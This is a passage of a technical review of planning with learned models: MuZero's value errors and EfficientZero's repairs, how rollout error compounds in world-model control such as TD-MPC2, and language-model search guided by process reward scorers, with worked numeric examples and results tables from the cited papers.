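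*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a smoothness assumption, that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss limits the model's value errors for the behaviour policy, which collected the training data. But a planner also needs accurate values for other policies, because it is searching for a better one.

For example, suppose a program has always turned left at a junction, for a reward of 1, and that turning right would bring 5. A model that predicts 1 for left and 0 for right has the correct value for the behaviour policy. The training data include no right turns that could correct the 0, and a search that relies on the model will never choose to turn right. If the model had instead predicted 10 for right, the program would have tried it and collected the data to correct the mistake. Training therefore tends to remove overestimates, while underestimates can survive if the program doesn't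 explore enough.

### What the hidden states contain

Guei and colleagues examined hidden states with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen. They used five games: 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For each game, they decoded hidden states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of unrolling and compared the pictures with what really happened.

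In the board games, the decoded stones were mostly correct after a few steps and blurry after 20. The decoded game still stayed close to the real one overall, even when the researchers unrolled the model from the first move to the last. In the Atari games, the decoded game stayed close only when they unrolled the model five steps at a time. Small moving objects were decoded least accurately, including Breakout's paddle, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong.

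Some of this blurring may be harmless. The score display also blurred in all three Atari games, and a model can usually predict the next rewards without knowing the score. An object missing from the decoded picture may also still be in the hidden state. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even without any unrolling, although the program played well. The ball covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

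The study probably overstates how closely MuZero's hidden states normally resemble real positions, because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the other networks, which encouraged hidden states that could be decoded. They gave the decoder 25 times as much weight in Atari as in the board games and added a second loss to keep the predicted states accurate, but the decoded images were still worse in Atari than in the board games. The decoder had little effect on playing strength in most games. It raised the rating by 89 points in Go and 49 in Gomoku, and lowered the Breakout score from 383 to 359.

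### Searching past the end of the game

Guei and colleagues decoded a Gomoku search tree in which some branches continued after Black had won. In one of them, White then also completed five in a row, but the predicted value still favoured Black.

The share of such nodes grew as the game neared its end and as the number of simulations rose, for instance to 1,600. This is expected, because a tree near the end of a game soon runs out of real continuations. If the search starts five moves before the end and reaches a depth of 15, a leaf at that depth lies ten steps beyond the end.

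To find out whether these leaves mislead the search, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model to the end of 500 Gomoku games and then for another 100 steps, comparing each predicted value with the game's result. The values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end and became less reliable after that. The researchers measured this only in Gomoku, so it is unknown how many steps the values would stay accurate in Atari games, where the models were less accurate.

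MuZero's training probably explains why the values remain reliable at first. Schrittwieser and colleagues treated the end of a game as a state that the game never leaves, and trained the network to keep predicting the same value there. A five-step unroll that starts from the final position continues five steps past it. The network learned to repeat the game's result over that distance and, in Gomoku, kept repeating it for about twice that distance.

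### When averaging reduces the error

MCTS chooses moves using average values, so errors in individual hidden states matter less if they cancel out. Guei and colleagues compared the prediction network's values for unrolled hidden states with its values for the real observations at the same points in the game. The difference isolates model error because it excludes any mistake the network makes in both cases.

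In Go, averaging the values over 15 or 30 steps reduced the error considerably, probably because some values were too high and others too low. The Gomoku errors behaved similarly and levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, because the errors, though bounded, tended to be in the same direction and so didn't cancel out.

The researchers conclude that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because planning corrects the errors. Their measurements only partly support this, because they follow the moves of recorded games. A search also has to evaluate moves that nobody played, and it favours moves with overestimated values.

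More search improved play in Go and Gomoku. It made no difference in Pong, where the program already got the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### Policies the model has not seen

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well the model values other policies. They trained 30 copies of MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the same actions earned in the real game.

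For the behaviour policy, the model's predictions were almost perfect one or a few steps ahead, but the error grew steadily up to the number of steps used in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The less likely the behaviour policy was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. No sensible player would choose many of these sequences, so He and colleagues also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same program learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a model doesn't assign a better policy a higher value, it can't help the search find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout,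 perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

MuZero's search hides much of this weakness because it relies on the policy prior, the probabilities that the prediction network gives each action. As in the Go programs, an untried action gets a selection bonus proportional to its prior. With MuZero's settings, an action with a prior of 1% has a bonus of only 0.09 after 50 simulations, on a value scale of 0 to 1, so the search will probably never try it. Since the prior imitates the behaviour policy, the search mostly explores actions for which the model is accurate.

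He and colleagues checked this by giving every action the same prior probability. In Cart Pole, this led the search to action sequences with larger value errors. Planning still worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the gains were much smaller than with a perfect model. In Breakout, planning with the learned prior never did better than the prior alone.

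This test demanded more of the model than normal play does. To isolate the model's contribution, the test replaced the value network with random rollouts. In Lunar Lander these ran for up to 128 steps, though the model had been trained to predict only ten steps ahead. MuZero normally stops much earlier and relies on its value estimate, so the complete failures don't mean that ordinary MuZero would fail in the same way without its prior.

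### How much search helps

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much of MuZero's performance depends on search in eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, two Atari games and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They switched off different uses of the search and scored each version from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the full program.

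| Use of the full search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| None (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it produced better targets and more useful games to learn from. A shallow search was also enough in most tasks. Limiting the tree to two steps during training still gave reasonable results in Go and Sokoban, and deeper trees made the program worse in a simplified Pac-Man game.

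After training, searching improved the score by 7.4 percentage points compared with not searching. But with 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual 10 to 150.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real game, which removes model error but leaves any errors in the values and the policy. Across the tasks, extra search with the perfect model raised the median score by only about 2 points. They then tried breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and examines all actions equally. Performance collapsed even with the perfect model, and in Sokoban it was far worse than following the prior without any search. The most likely cause is that the value network misjudges states reached by unlikely actions, so the prior protects the search from value errors at the leaves as well as from model error.

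In the simplified Pac-Man game, the researchers could partly separate the two errors by comparing planning with the learned model to planning with the real game. In mazes the program hadn't been trained on, scores began to fall sharply beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but didn't begin to fall until about 3,125 with the real game. Model error therefore accounts for the early decline, and the later one must come from the values and the policy.

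### EfficientZero's repairs

MuZero does much worse when it has little experience to learn from. On a benchmark that allows about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 22.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with three changes.

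They first added a consistency loss. After each unrolled step, the program runs the representation network on the real next observation and penalises the dynamics network if its predicted hidden state differs. A reward or value is a single number, while a hidden state has at least several hundred, so the dynamics network gets far more information from each step.

The second change was to predict a value prefix, the sum of the discounted rewards so far along a line, instead of each reward separately. In Pong, it can be easy to tell that a player will miss the ball but hard to tell when. If the network cannot determine which of three steps will lose the point, it might predict −0.5 for each, which adds up to −1.5. EfficientZero uses a recurrent network that takes the whole sequence of hidden states as input, so it can predict a total of −1 without identifying the step. In a test on Pong, predicting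 rewards separately gave a lower error on the training data, but predicting the value prefix gave a much lower error on new data after five steps.

Third, EfficientZero uses fewer of a game's rewards in the value target as the game gets older, because a weaker policy chose the actions in old games. It then runs a new search with the current policy to estimate the remaining rewards. In the game Up'n Down, this reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569.

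Ye and colleagues tested the changes by removing them one at a time:

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the correction for old games | about 147% | about 84% |

The median is a better summary than the mean here because EfficientZero's score of more than 1,400% in one game, Breakout, contributes about 55 percentage points to the mean of 194.3%. The consistency loss mattered most by either measure.

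Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder after freezing the other networks, so it could not influence the hidden states. When the model was trained without the consistency loss, the decoder could reconstruct the current screen but not future screens from the states predicted by the dynamics network. With the loss, it could roughly reconstruct both. The decoder had been trained on the representation network's hidden states, so its failure shows that the dynamics network's states differed from those, though they may still have contained the same information.

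The repairs matter less when data are plentiful. Ye and colleagues found that with more data, the value prefix helped mainly early in training and the correction for old games was unnecessary. The consistency loss still made training faster. Guei and colleagues, who did not limit training to two hours of play, found that the consistency loss made the decoded Breakout screens much clearer but had no clear effect on the score, which ranged from 359 to 384 with the loss and from 331 to 367 without it.

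Like the original training, the consistency loss doesn't directly correct predictions for actions the program has never tried, because it compares predicted and real states only for actions the program has taken.

### Later versions

Several successors change how MuZero represents or searches the future. *OptionZero* (2025) plans with learned options, which are sequences of actions that the search can treat as a single step, so it can look further ahead in fewer steps. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand several parts of the tree in parallel. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) divides the hidden state into slots for the objects in a scene. The paper still describes MuZero-style methods as unrolling the model for K steps and fitting it to rewards, values and policies.

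*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MuZero's loss, as normally used, doesn't always lead to the correct model and value function, even though it is meant to produce accurate values.

A loss of this kind can be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. A correct random model predicts each state half the time, so its prediction differs from the real outcome in half of all cases, and its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an average squared error of only 0.25, even though no such state exists.

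The second model gets the average value right but merges the two outcomes, so a planner that may need to act differently after each one can't prepare for either. MuZero's original dynamics network is also deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections to the loss and find that deterministic models can be enough to predict accurate values, but that stochastic models trained with a corrected loss still have an advantage.

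## Control from learned world models: how far to trust a simulated future

MuZero played Go well with a model that it had trained only five steps at a time, but longer searches added little to its Atari scores. Robot control is closer to Atari. A walking robot's program chooses a number for each motor many times a second, and it has no exact rules for predicting what happens when the robot pushes off with one foot. The program therefore learns a model, called a world model, but it must eventually stop simulating and rely on a value estimate. The best place to stop depends on two errors. Model error grows as the rollout gets longer, while discounting reduces the effect of errors in the final value estimate.

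### How small errors compound

Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one, so it inherits all the earlier errors and adds a new one. Suppose that each step adds a new error of at most ε and multiplies any existing error by at most L. The error e_k after k steps then satisfies

$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

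If L = 1, the bound is simply kε. For ε = 0.01 it takes these values:

| Steps | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.200 | 1.867 |

L depends on the system. A pendulum with friction comes to rest in the same place wherever it started, so errors in its position fade and L is below 1. A pole balancing on its end falls faster the further it leans, so a small error in its angle grows and L is above 1.

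Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, prove a bound of this form for models of networks, such as a set of software agents and the tools they call. Errors spread along the links, so L depends partly on how the network is connected. But L describes the worst case and can be a poor forecast of the actual error. In their simulations with 50 nodes, the fully connected network had the largest estimated L, about 225, but the smallest median error after 32 steps. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have most of the links, had an L of only 24, but their rollouts diverged with all three random seeds.

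A planner mainly needs the return, which is the sum of the discounted rewards. Suppose the model has a chance of at most ε of getting each step wrong. The chance that a rollout has left the real course by step t is then at most tε. If rewards range from 0 to R, the expected error in the reward at step t is at most tεR. Adding up the steps from 0 to H − 1, without discounting, gives

$$\varepsilon R\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t=\varepsilon R\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

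With ε = 1% and R = 1, the bound is 0.45 for 10 steps, 1.9 for 20 and 7.8 for 40, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the bound. Discounting slows this growth.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound with a second term, γ^H·Hε·V_max, for the value estimate at the leaf, the state where the rollout ends. V_max is the largest possible value. By step H the rollout may have gone off course, with probability Hε, in which case the planner evaluates the wrong state. With γ = 0.99 in the same example, V_max is 100, and for ten steps the reward term is 0.42 and the leaf term is 9.0. In the worst case, then, nearly all the effect of model error comes from evaluating the wrong state at the leaf.

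### Choosing a rollout length

Take a planner with a discount factor of 0.9, a leaf error of 5, and a model whose predicted reward at step t is off by 0.2t. If all the errors point the same way, the total error for a rollout of H steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}0.9^t\times0.2\,t\;+\;0.9^H\times5$$

| H | Error from rewards | Error from the leaf | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
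| 1 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 4.05 | 4.23 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3.28 | 4.22 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 2.95 | 4.42 |

The best length is three steps. Going from H to H + 1 adds 0.9^H × 0.2H to the reward error and removes 0.9^H × 0.5 from the leaf's contribution, so an extra step reduces the total error as long as 0.2H is below 0.5. The best length would rise to five or six steps if the model had half the reward error, and fall to two if the value function had half the leaf error. The totals for two, three and four steps lie within 2% of each other, so choosing among them makes little difference here.

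This example leaves out the displaced leaf. The planner applies its value function to the state it has predicted, which differs from the one it would really reach. If this changes the leaf's value by 0.2 for every step simulated, the totals for one, two and three steps become 4.68, 4.55 and 4.59, and the best length falls to two. At 0.5 per step, the best length is one, with a total of 4.95, which is hardly better than not using the model. The leaf error may also grow along the rollout, because the predicted states become less like those in the training data.

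### Planning with a lower discount factor

A planner can also shorten its horizon without cutting off the rollout by using a discount factor lower than the true one. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, and 0.9 gives roughly 10.

Shortening the planning horizon makes plans worse when the model is exact. But Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that it can make plans better when the planner has estimated its model from data.

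Suppose a program can take a reward of 2 now or try for a prize of 10 that comes 20 steps later. The true discount factor is 0.99 and the true chance of success is 10%, so trying is worth only 0.99²⁰ × 10 × 0.1 = 0.82. The program estimates the chance of success from two earlier attempts. There is a 19% chance that at least one of them succeeded, in which case the program estimates the chance of success at 50% or more, values trying at 4.09 or more, and makes the wrong choice. If it plans with a discount factor of 0.9 instead, even a guaranteed prize is worth only 1.22, so it always takes the 2.

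After 100 attempts, the program would almost never overestimate the chance of winning the prize by enough to make the wrong choice, so it would no longer need the lower discount factor. The lower factor could even do harm. If the prize came half the time, trying for it would be worth 4.09, but a program planning with a discount factor of 0.9 would not try, however much data it had.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect with learning theory. The planning horizon limits how complex a policy the planner can derive from its data, much as a statistician with few data points fits a straight line instead of a curve. Their bounds are loose because they don't account for the structure of a particular environment, so they are more useful for explaining why a lower discount factor can help than for choosing one.

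### Training a value function on simulated steps

Programs also use learned models between real steps to train their value functions. Dyna, a design Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, learns from simulated steps in the same way as from real ones.

MBPO, a 2019 method by Michael Janner and colleagues, is a version of Dyna that uses short rollouts starting from states the program has actually visited. If a robot has walked for 500 steps, the model can start from step 500 and only has to predict the next few steps accurately. Lin and colleagues note that MBPO also has a theoretical guarantee that the policy keeps improving. But short rollouts stay close to the states older policies visited, so they provide little information about situations that only a better policy would reach.

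Value expansion instead uses the model to compute learning targets, replacing the one-step target of temporal-difference learning with H simulated rewards plus the discounted value of the state after them. This is the same truncated sum that a planner uses, so it has the same two errors.

If model error were the main obstacle, a perfect model should make long expansions very useful. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) by giving the learning program the simulator itself as its model. They used five control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to running on two legs, with rollouts of 0 to 30 steps and nine random seeds each.

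The gains levelled off by about five steps. Final performance with the perfect model was at most about 20% higher than without expansion, and in some tasks longer rollouts made it worse. A learned model brought almost no improvement in final performance. In four small Atari-like games, expansion did not help even with the perfect model.

Palenicek and colleagues investigated why longer rollouts helped so little. Longer rollouts made the targets much noisier, but removing the noise changed little. The average target was almost the same at every rollout length, which suggests that the value function was already accurate on average, so longer rollouts had little error to remove from the value estimate at the end of the rollout.

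They also tested using rollouts to adjust the policy, by calculating how small changes in actions would affect the simulated return. Long rollouts harmed this method. In one running task, the calculated adjustments became highly unstable with rollouts of 3 or more steps in the perfect model, but only with 20 or more in the learned one. The learned model may have smoothed out the sudden forces when a foot hits the ground.

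Retrace, which needs no learned model, builds its multi-step targets from recorded real steps and corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the actions. It performed about as well as expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster at five steps. Palenicek and colleagues point out that these results don't apply to Dyna, because a perfect model would give it unlimited experience equivalent to real data.

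### Values of states that cannot occur

A model can predict states that don't exist. Suppose every square a robot can reach has a value of at most 1, but the value network assigns 3 to a position inside a wall. If the model wrongly predicts that a step forward leads into the wall, a simulated update with γ = 0.9 moves the value of that step towards 2.7. The robot can never enter the wall, so no real experience will correct the 3. Each real step forward lowers the step's value again, but Dyna programs typically make several simulated updates for every real one.

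Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call this the hallucinated value hypothesis. They compared four versions of Dyna, which simulate either forwards or backwards and update over either one step or several. Three of them can move a real state's value towards a simulated state's value.

The fourth version combines backward simulation with updates over several steps. It starts from a real state, predicts which states could have led there, and updates those earlier states using the simulated rewards and the value of the real state at the end. If the model invents a state, that state may get a wrong value, but that value is not used to update any real state. In an environment built to provoke the problem, the other three versions failed when the model was imperfect and this one did not. The same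 pattern appeared in three standard test problems, so it is less likely to be an artefact of the special environment.

Backward models have a difficulty of their own, because the correct prediction changes whenever the policy does. If two states both lead to a third, which one preceded it depends on how often the policy visits each. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting the model's data with a fixed policy, which a program that learns as it acts can't do.

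### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

The five tasks in Palenicek and colleagues' study were fairly simple, and leaf error can be very large in harder ones. TD-MPC2, a control program that Nicklas Hansen and colleagues published in 2023, plans a few steps ahead with a learned model. It simulates many random action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus the value of its last state, and samples new sequences close to the best ones. A policy network generates some of the sequences, and the value function learns to predict how well that policy would do.

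Lin and colleagues compared those values with the policy's average return over 100 real episodes. On a one-legged robot with 4 control signals, the values were 15% too high. On a simulated dog with 36, they were 231% too high, and on two tasks for a humanoid robot with 61, they were 746% and 2,159% too high.

In the MuZero junction example, an overestimate is corrected because the program tries the action and learns from the result. TD-MPC2 lacks this safeguard because its planner chooses the real actions, while its value function evaluates the actions the policy network would choose. Suppose the value function overrates an action that the policy favours. If a few simulated steps show that the action leads to poor rewards, the planner picks another, so the program never collects the experience that would correct the value. Training then spreads the error to other states, and the planner relies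 on the wrong value when its short rollouts later end before the poor rewards.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, which takes fewer than ten lines of code, adds a term to the policy's training that favours actions the planner has taken, so that the value function evaluates actions it has data on. This greatly reduced the overestimation and more than doubled average performance on a set of humanoid tasks, but the average gain was slight on seven dog and humanoid tasks from another benchmark. Sikchi and colleagues had solved the same mismatch by keeping the planner close to the policy instead, which restricts what the planner can explore.

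In two tasks, a policy that only imitated the planner, without using the value function to improve itself, did almost as well. Staying close to familiar actions therefore seems to matter more than the exact method.

TD-MPC2 performs well on some tasks despite overestimating values, so the error percentages alone don't show how much harm the overestimation does. Lin and colleagues attribute this performance to planning, which reduces the influence of value errors by a factor of at least γ^(H−1). But with γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the guaranteed reduction is only 2%. A more important reason may be that overrating all the options by similar amounts doesn't change their order.

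Whether the value function overestimates or underestimates also depends on whose actions it evaluates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's value function to evaluate episodes played by a much stronger policy on a task where the dog has to run, and found that its values were too low. A version that had collected its data without the planner gave nearly the same value to every episode, while the version with the planner made much smaller errors. So the value function learns something about good actions from the planner's data, but its errors about the policy's bad actions remain uncorrected.

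### Which prediction errors matter

A model can mispredict the next state without affecting any decision. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) measures how much this matters in a small grid world, where the planner has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the 12 numbers that describe a state, six affect the task and six are distractions, such as the coordinates of an object that moves at random. The researchers added random errors to one group or the other.

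Two models with almost equal total error, 0.151 and 0.152, led to success rates of 97% and 37%. The first, which had errors only in the distractions, did as well as a perfect model. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was only −0.25 for total error, compared with −0.84 for error in the six relevant numbers. Deeper search made errors in the relevant numbers more harmful but did not change the effect of errors in the distractions.

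This result is partly due to the experiment's design. The planner evaluated its leaves with a table of exact values that depends only on the six relevant numbers, so errors in the distractions couldn't affect the evaluation. A learned value function might respond to the distractions too. Relevance also depends on the task. When the researchers made one of the distractions, a colour, determine which of two goals was safe, errors in that colour lowered success from 97% to 82%.

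The new measure worked less well for the seven models that the researchers trained from data, and neither kind of error ranked them reliably. The model with the smallest relevant error, 0.011, succeeded only 4% of the time, because it had learned to ignore the distractions and its rollouts drifted away from anything in its training data. Another model had learned from 12,000 random moves, which hardly ever included picking up the key. It predicted that the robot would still not have the key after picking it up, so every plan that went through the door looked hopeless and the model never succeeded. Because the event is so rare, an error like this can ruin a plan with little effect on the average error.

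Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, went further and didn't train their model to predict states at all. Their program learns to reach goals from fixed recordings, without trying actions during training. If each step gives a reward of −1, a state d steps before the goal in a recording has the value −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), or −9.56 for ten steps and γ = 0.99. The program trains its hidden states only to predict these values. This is value equivalence, as in MuZero, but the targets don't contain the network's own estimates, so they can't pass on its errors. They do reflect the recorded route, which may be a detour.

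VPFlow reached the goal in 63.2% of attempts on 17 sets of tasks in which it received the state directly, compared with 32.9% for the best program without a model. On 13 sets with images as input, the rates were 37.6% and 27.5%. Hu and Xu also trained a version to predict its next hidden state. This reduced the prediction error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but the success rate did not improve on any of the four sets they tested. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on one set and from 79.2% to zero on another.

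The drop to zero is weak evidence against state prediction in general. The network learned hidden states that were trivial to predict and contained no useful information, and this version had none of the usual safeguards against that. In EfficientZero, by contrast, training the model to match the next hidden state was the most valuable of the three changes.

Hu and Xu also followed successful episodes in one task for 16 simulated steps. VPFlow's predicted hidden states were further from the real ones than those of the state-predicting version, but its value error was usually smaller. Value error here is the difference between the network's values for the predicted state and the real one, so it measures the effect of model error. The test doesn't show that the values were correct, because the error would be zero if the network gave both states the same wrong value.

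Both 2026 papers conclude that a model's average state error is a poor guide to how well it supports planning. Their evidence comes from a tiny grid world and from goal-reaching tasks in which values have a simple formula, and neither paper measured leaf error. The conclusion may not hold for robots that must trade off several rewards or learn while they act.

### What the corrections cost

One way to limit the damage is to stop relying on a rollout where the model's predictions are uncertain. An ensemble, a group of models trained separately on similar data, gives a rough measure of this uncertainty, since the models' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce. STEVE, a value expansion method from 2018, calculates a target for each rollout length and weights it by the inverse of its variance across the ensemble. Suppose the targets for zero, one and two steps are 10, 8 and 20,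 with variances of 4, 1 and 16. The weights are then 0.25, 1 and 0.0625, which give a weighted average of 8.95, compared with a plain average of 12.67.

Programs that learn from fixed recordings need a stricter rule, because they can't test a promising plan before relying on it. Hu and Xu list several methods that penalise or cut off uncertain rollouts, including MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020. Where the model is uncertain, MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, while MOReL ends the rollout and assigns a large negative reward.

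Ensembles multiply the compute needed for training and simulation by roughly the number of models. Strict limits also rule out good plans that pass through unfamiliar states. And the models can all make the same error. If the recordings contain almost no key pickups, five networks may all predict that picking up the key changes nothing.

Using pessimistic values takes less computation. VPFlow trains two value networks and uses the lower output both to improve its policy and to plan, which counteracts the tendency to choose overrated actions. However, the lower of two unbiased estimates is too low on average, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. When the program can still collect data, pessimism may also keep it from trying actions it has underrated.

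Restricting where the planner searches can matter even more. VPFlow's policy turns random noise into a sequence of 16 actions similar to those in the recordings, and the planner searches for good noise instead of good actions. Averaged over all 30 sets of tasks, the program succeeded 28.0% of the time without search and 52.1% when it searched over noise. Searching directly over actions lowered the rate to 10.0%, probably because the planner found unfamiliar actions that the model and value function overrated. However, a planner that stays close to the recordings can't find solutions very different from them.

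Most control programs also replan. In model predictive control, a program plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the real state and plans again. Each new plan therefore starts without the prediction error accumulated in the previous one. But each plan requires a new search, and a robot that chooses an action 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds for it.

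Replanning doesn't correct a mistake that the model or the value function repeats in every plan. Wang, Fan and Huang's planner replanned after every step, yet the program with the faulty key prediction wandered on the wrong side of the door until time ran out. Similarly, a planner that slightly overvalues waiting one more step can choose to wait at every step.

The last corrections concern the end of the plan. A learned terminal value lets a program like TD-MPC2 use short rollouts, but it introduces leaf error. Control engineers often use a terminal constraint instead of a learned value or alongside it, requiring every plan to end in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this could mean ending every plan at a standstill in a safe place. If such a plan exists now, one also exists at the next step, because the car can carry out the rest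 of the old plan and stay where it stops.

This makes safety independent of any value estimate, but it restricts the planner. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. If its plans cover only two seconds, it can never drive faster than 10 metres per second. The guarantee also assumes that the model is correct, so engineers using a learned model must add a safety margin for prediction error, which makes the car slower still.

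## Language models that search over plans with a learned scorer

A language model can plan in writing by proposing one step at a time, such as a line of a mathematical solution, a clause of a database query or a click on a web page. A second model scores each partial plan, and a search extends the plans with the highest scores. The partial plan is the leaf, and the scorer is the evaluation function. The scorer is usually either a process reward model (a network that scores partial solutions) or an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge.

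In mathematics and coding, adding a step has only one outcome, a longer text, so any error in the estimate is leaf error. A web agent that looks ahead must also predict what a click will do, which adds model error. (The "time horizon" in AI evaluations is a different quantity: the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete.)

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studied step-level beam search, a widely used method. In one setting, the language model writes 64 possible first steps, and the search keeps the eight that the scorer rates highest. The model then writes eight continuations of each, which makes 64 again, and this repeats until all eight solutions are complete. Tree search also stores the plans it has set aside, so it can return to one if the others start to look worse.

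### What the score stands for

People often read the score as a probability. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define it as the chance that a given language model will reach a correct answer if it continues from the current point. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward model" for a network that judges only whether each step is correct, and notes that other researchers sometimes use the term for one that estimates the chance of eventual success. The two kinds of score can disagree. For example, rewriting an equation in an equivalent but messier form is a correct step, but it may lower the chance of solving the equation.

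Nobody can read the chance of success off a half-finished solution. Early projects paid people to label the steps, which *FunPRM* (2026), a paper on scoring computer code, calls prohibitively expensive at scale. Most researchers now let the language model finish the solution K times and count the correct results:

$$\hat p=\frac{\text{number of correct completions}}{K}$$

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes the same procedure for mathematics. If two of eight completions are correct, the label is 0.25.

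A single label based on eight completions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the true chance of success is 25%. If the true chance is 5%, all eight completions fail 66% of the time, which gives a label of 0 to a partial solution that could still succeed. Training on many similar examples averages out much of this noise, as it does for a value network that learns from game results.

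A learned scorer's estimates depend on the model that wrote its training completions, and averaging over more completions doesn't remove that dependence. Suppose a strong model finishes a half-written proof correctly 70% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. A scorer trained on the strong model's completions will give the proof about 0.7, which is far too optimistic if the weak model has to finish it. Park and colleagues note that the scorer isn't told which model or search method is being used, although the chance of success depends on both.

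The labels also cover only the solution lengths that occurred in training. If every training solution ended within 30 steps, the scorer will still return a number for a plan that is unfinished at step 80, but no label shows how often such plans succeed.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), Chen, White and colleagues tested how much a search depends on its scorer. CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code, wrote database queries for 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset. It also wrote short Python programs for 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

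The experiments compared tree search with two simpler methods. In re-ranking, the model writes five complete programs and the scorer picks one. In iterative correction, the model revises its program for up to ten rounds, guided by the scorer.

To control the scorer's accuracy, they first simulated one with access to the correct answer. It returned the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction when τ was 0.8 or lower, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. Iterative correction usually needed a perfect scorer to clearly outperform re-ranking.

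Tree search probably needs a better scorer than re-ranking does, because re-ranking makes a single selection and tree search makes many. If a search makes ten selections in a row and each has a 90% chance of keeping the correct plan, that plan remains after all ten only about 35% of the time. At 99% per selection, it remains about 90% of the time.

Real language models mostly fell short. Chen and colleagues gave each scorer pairs of one correct and one wrong program and counted how often the correct one got the higher score:

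| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B, after running the programs | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, after running the programs | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

The last two rows show the effect of checking by execution. The researchers examined 50 pairs from Bird that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, and in half of them it had ranked first a query that couldn't run. They therefore gave every program that crashed a score of 0 and added the output of the others to the scorer's input. This helped much less in mathematics, where a program with faulty reasoning usually still runs and prints a number.

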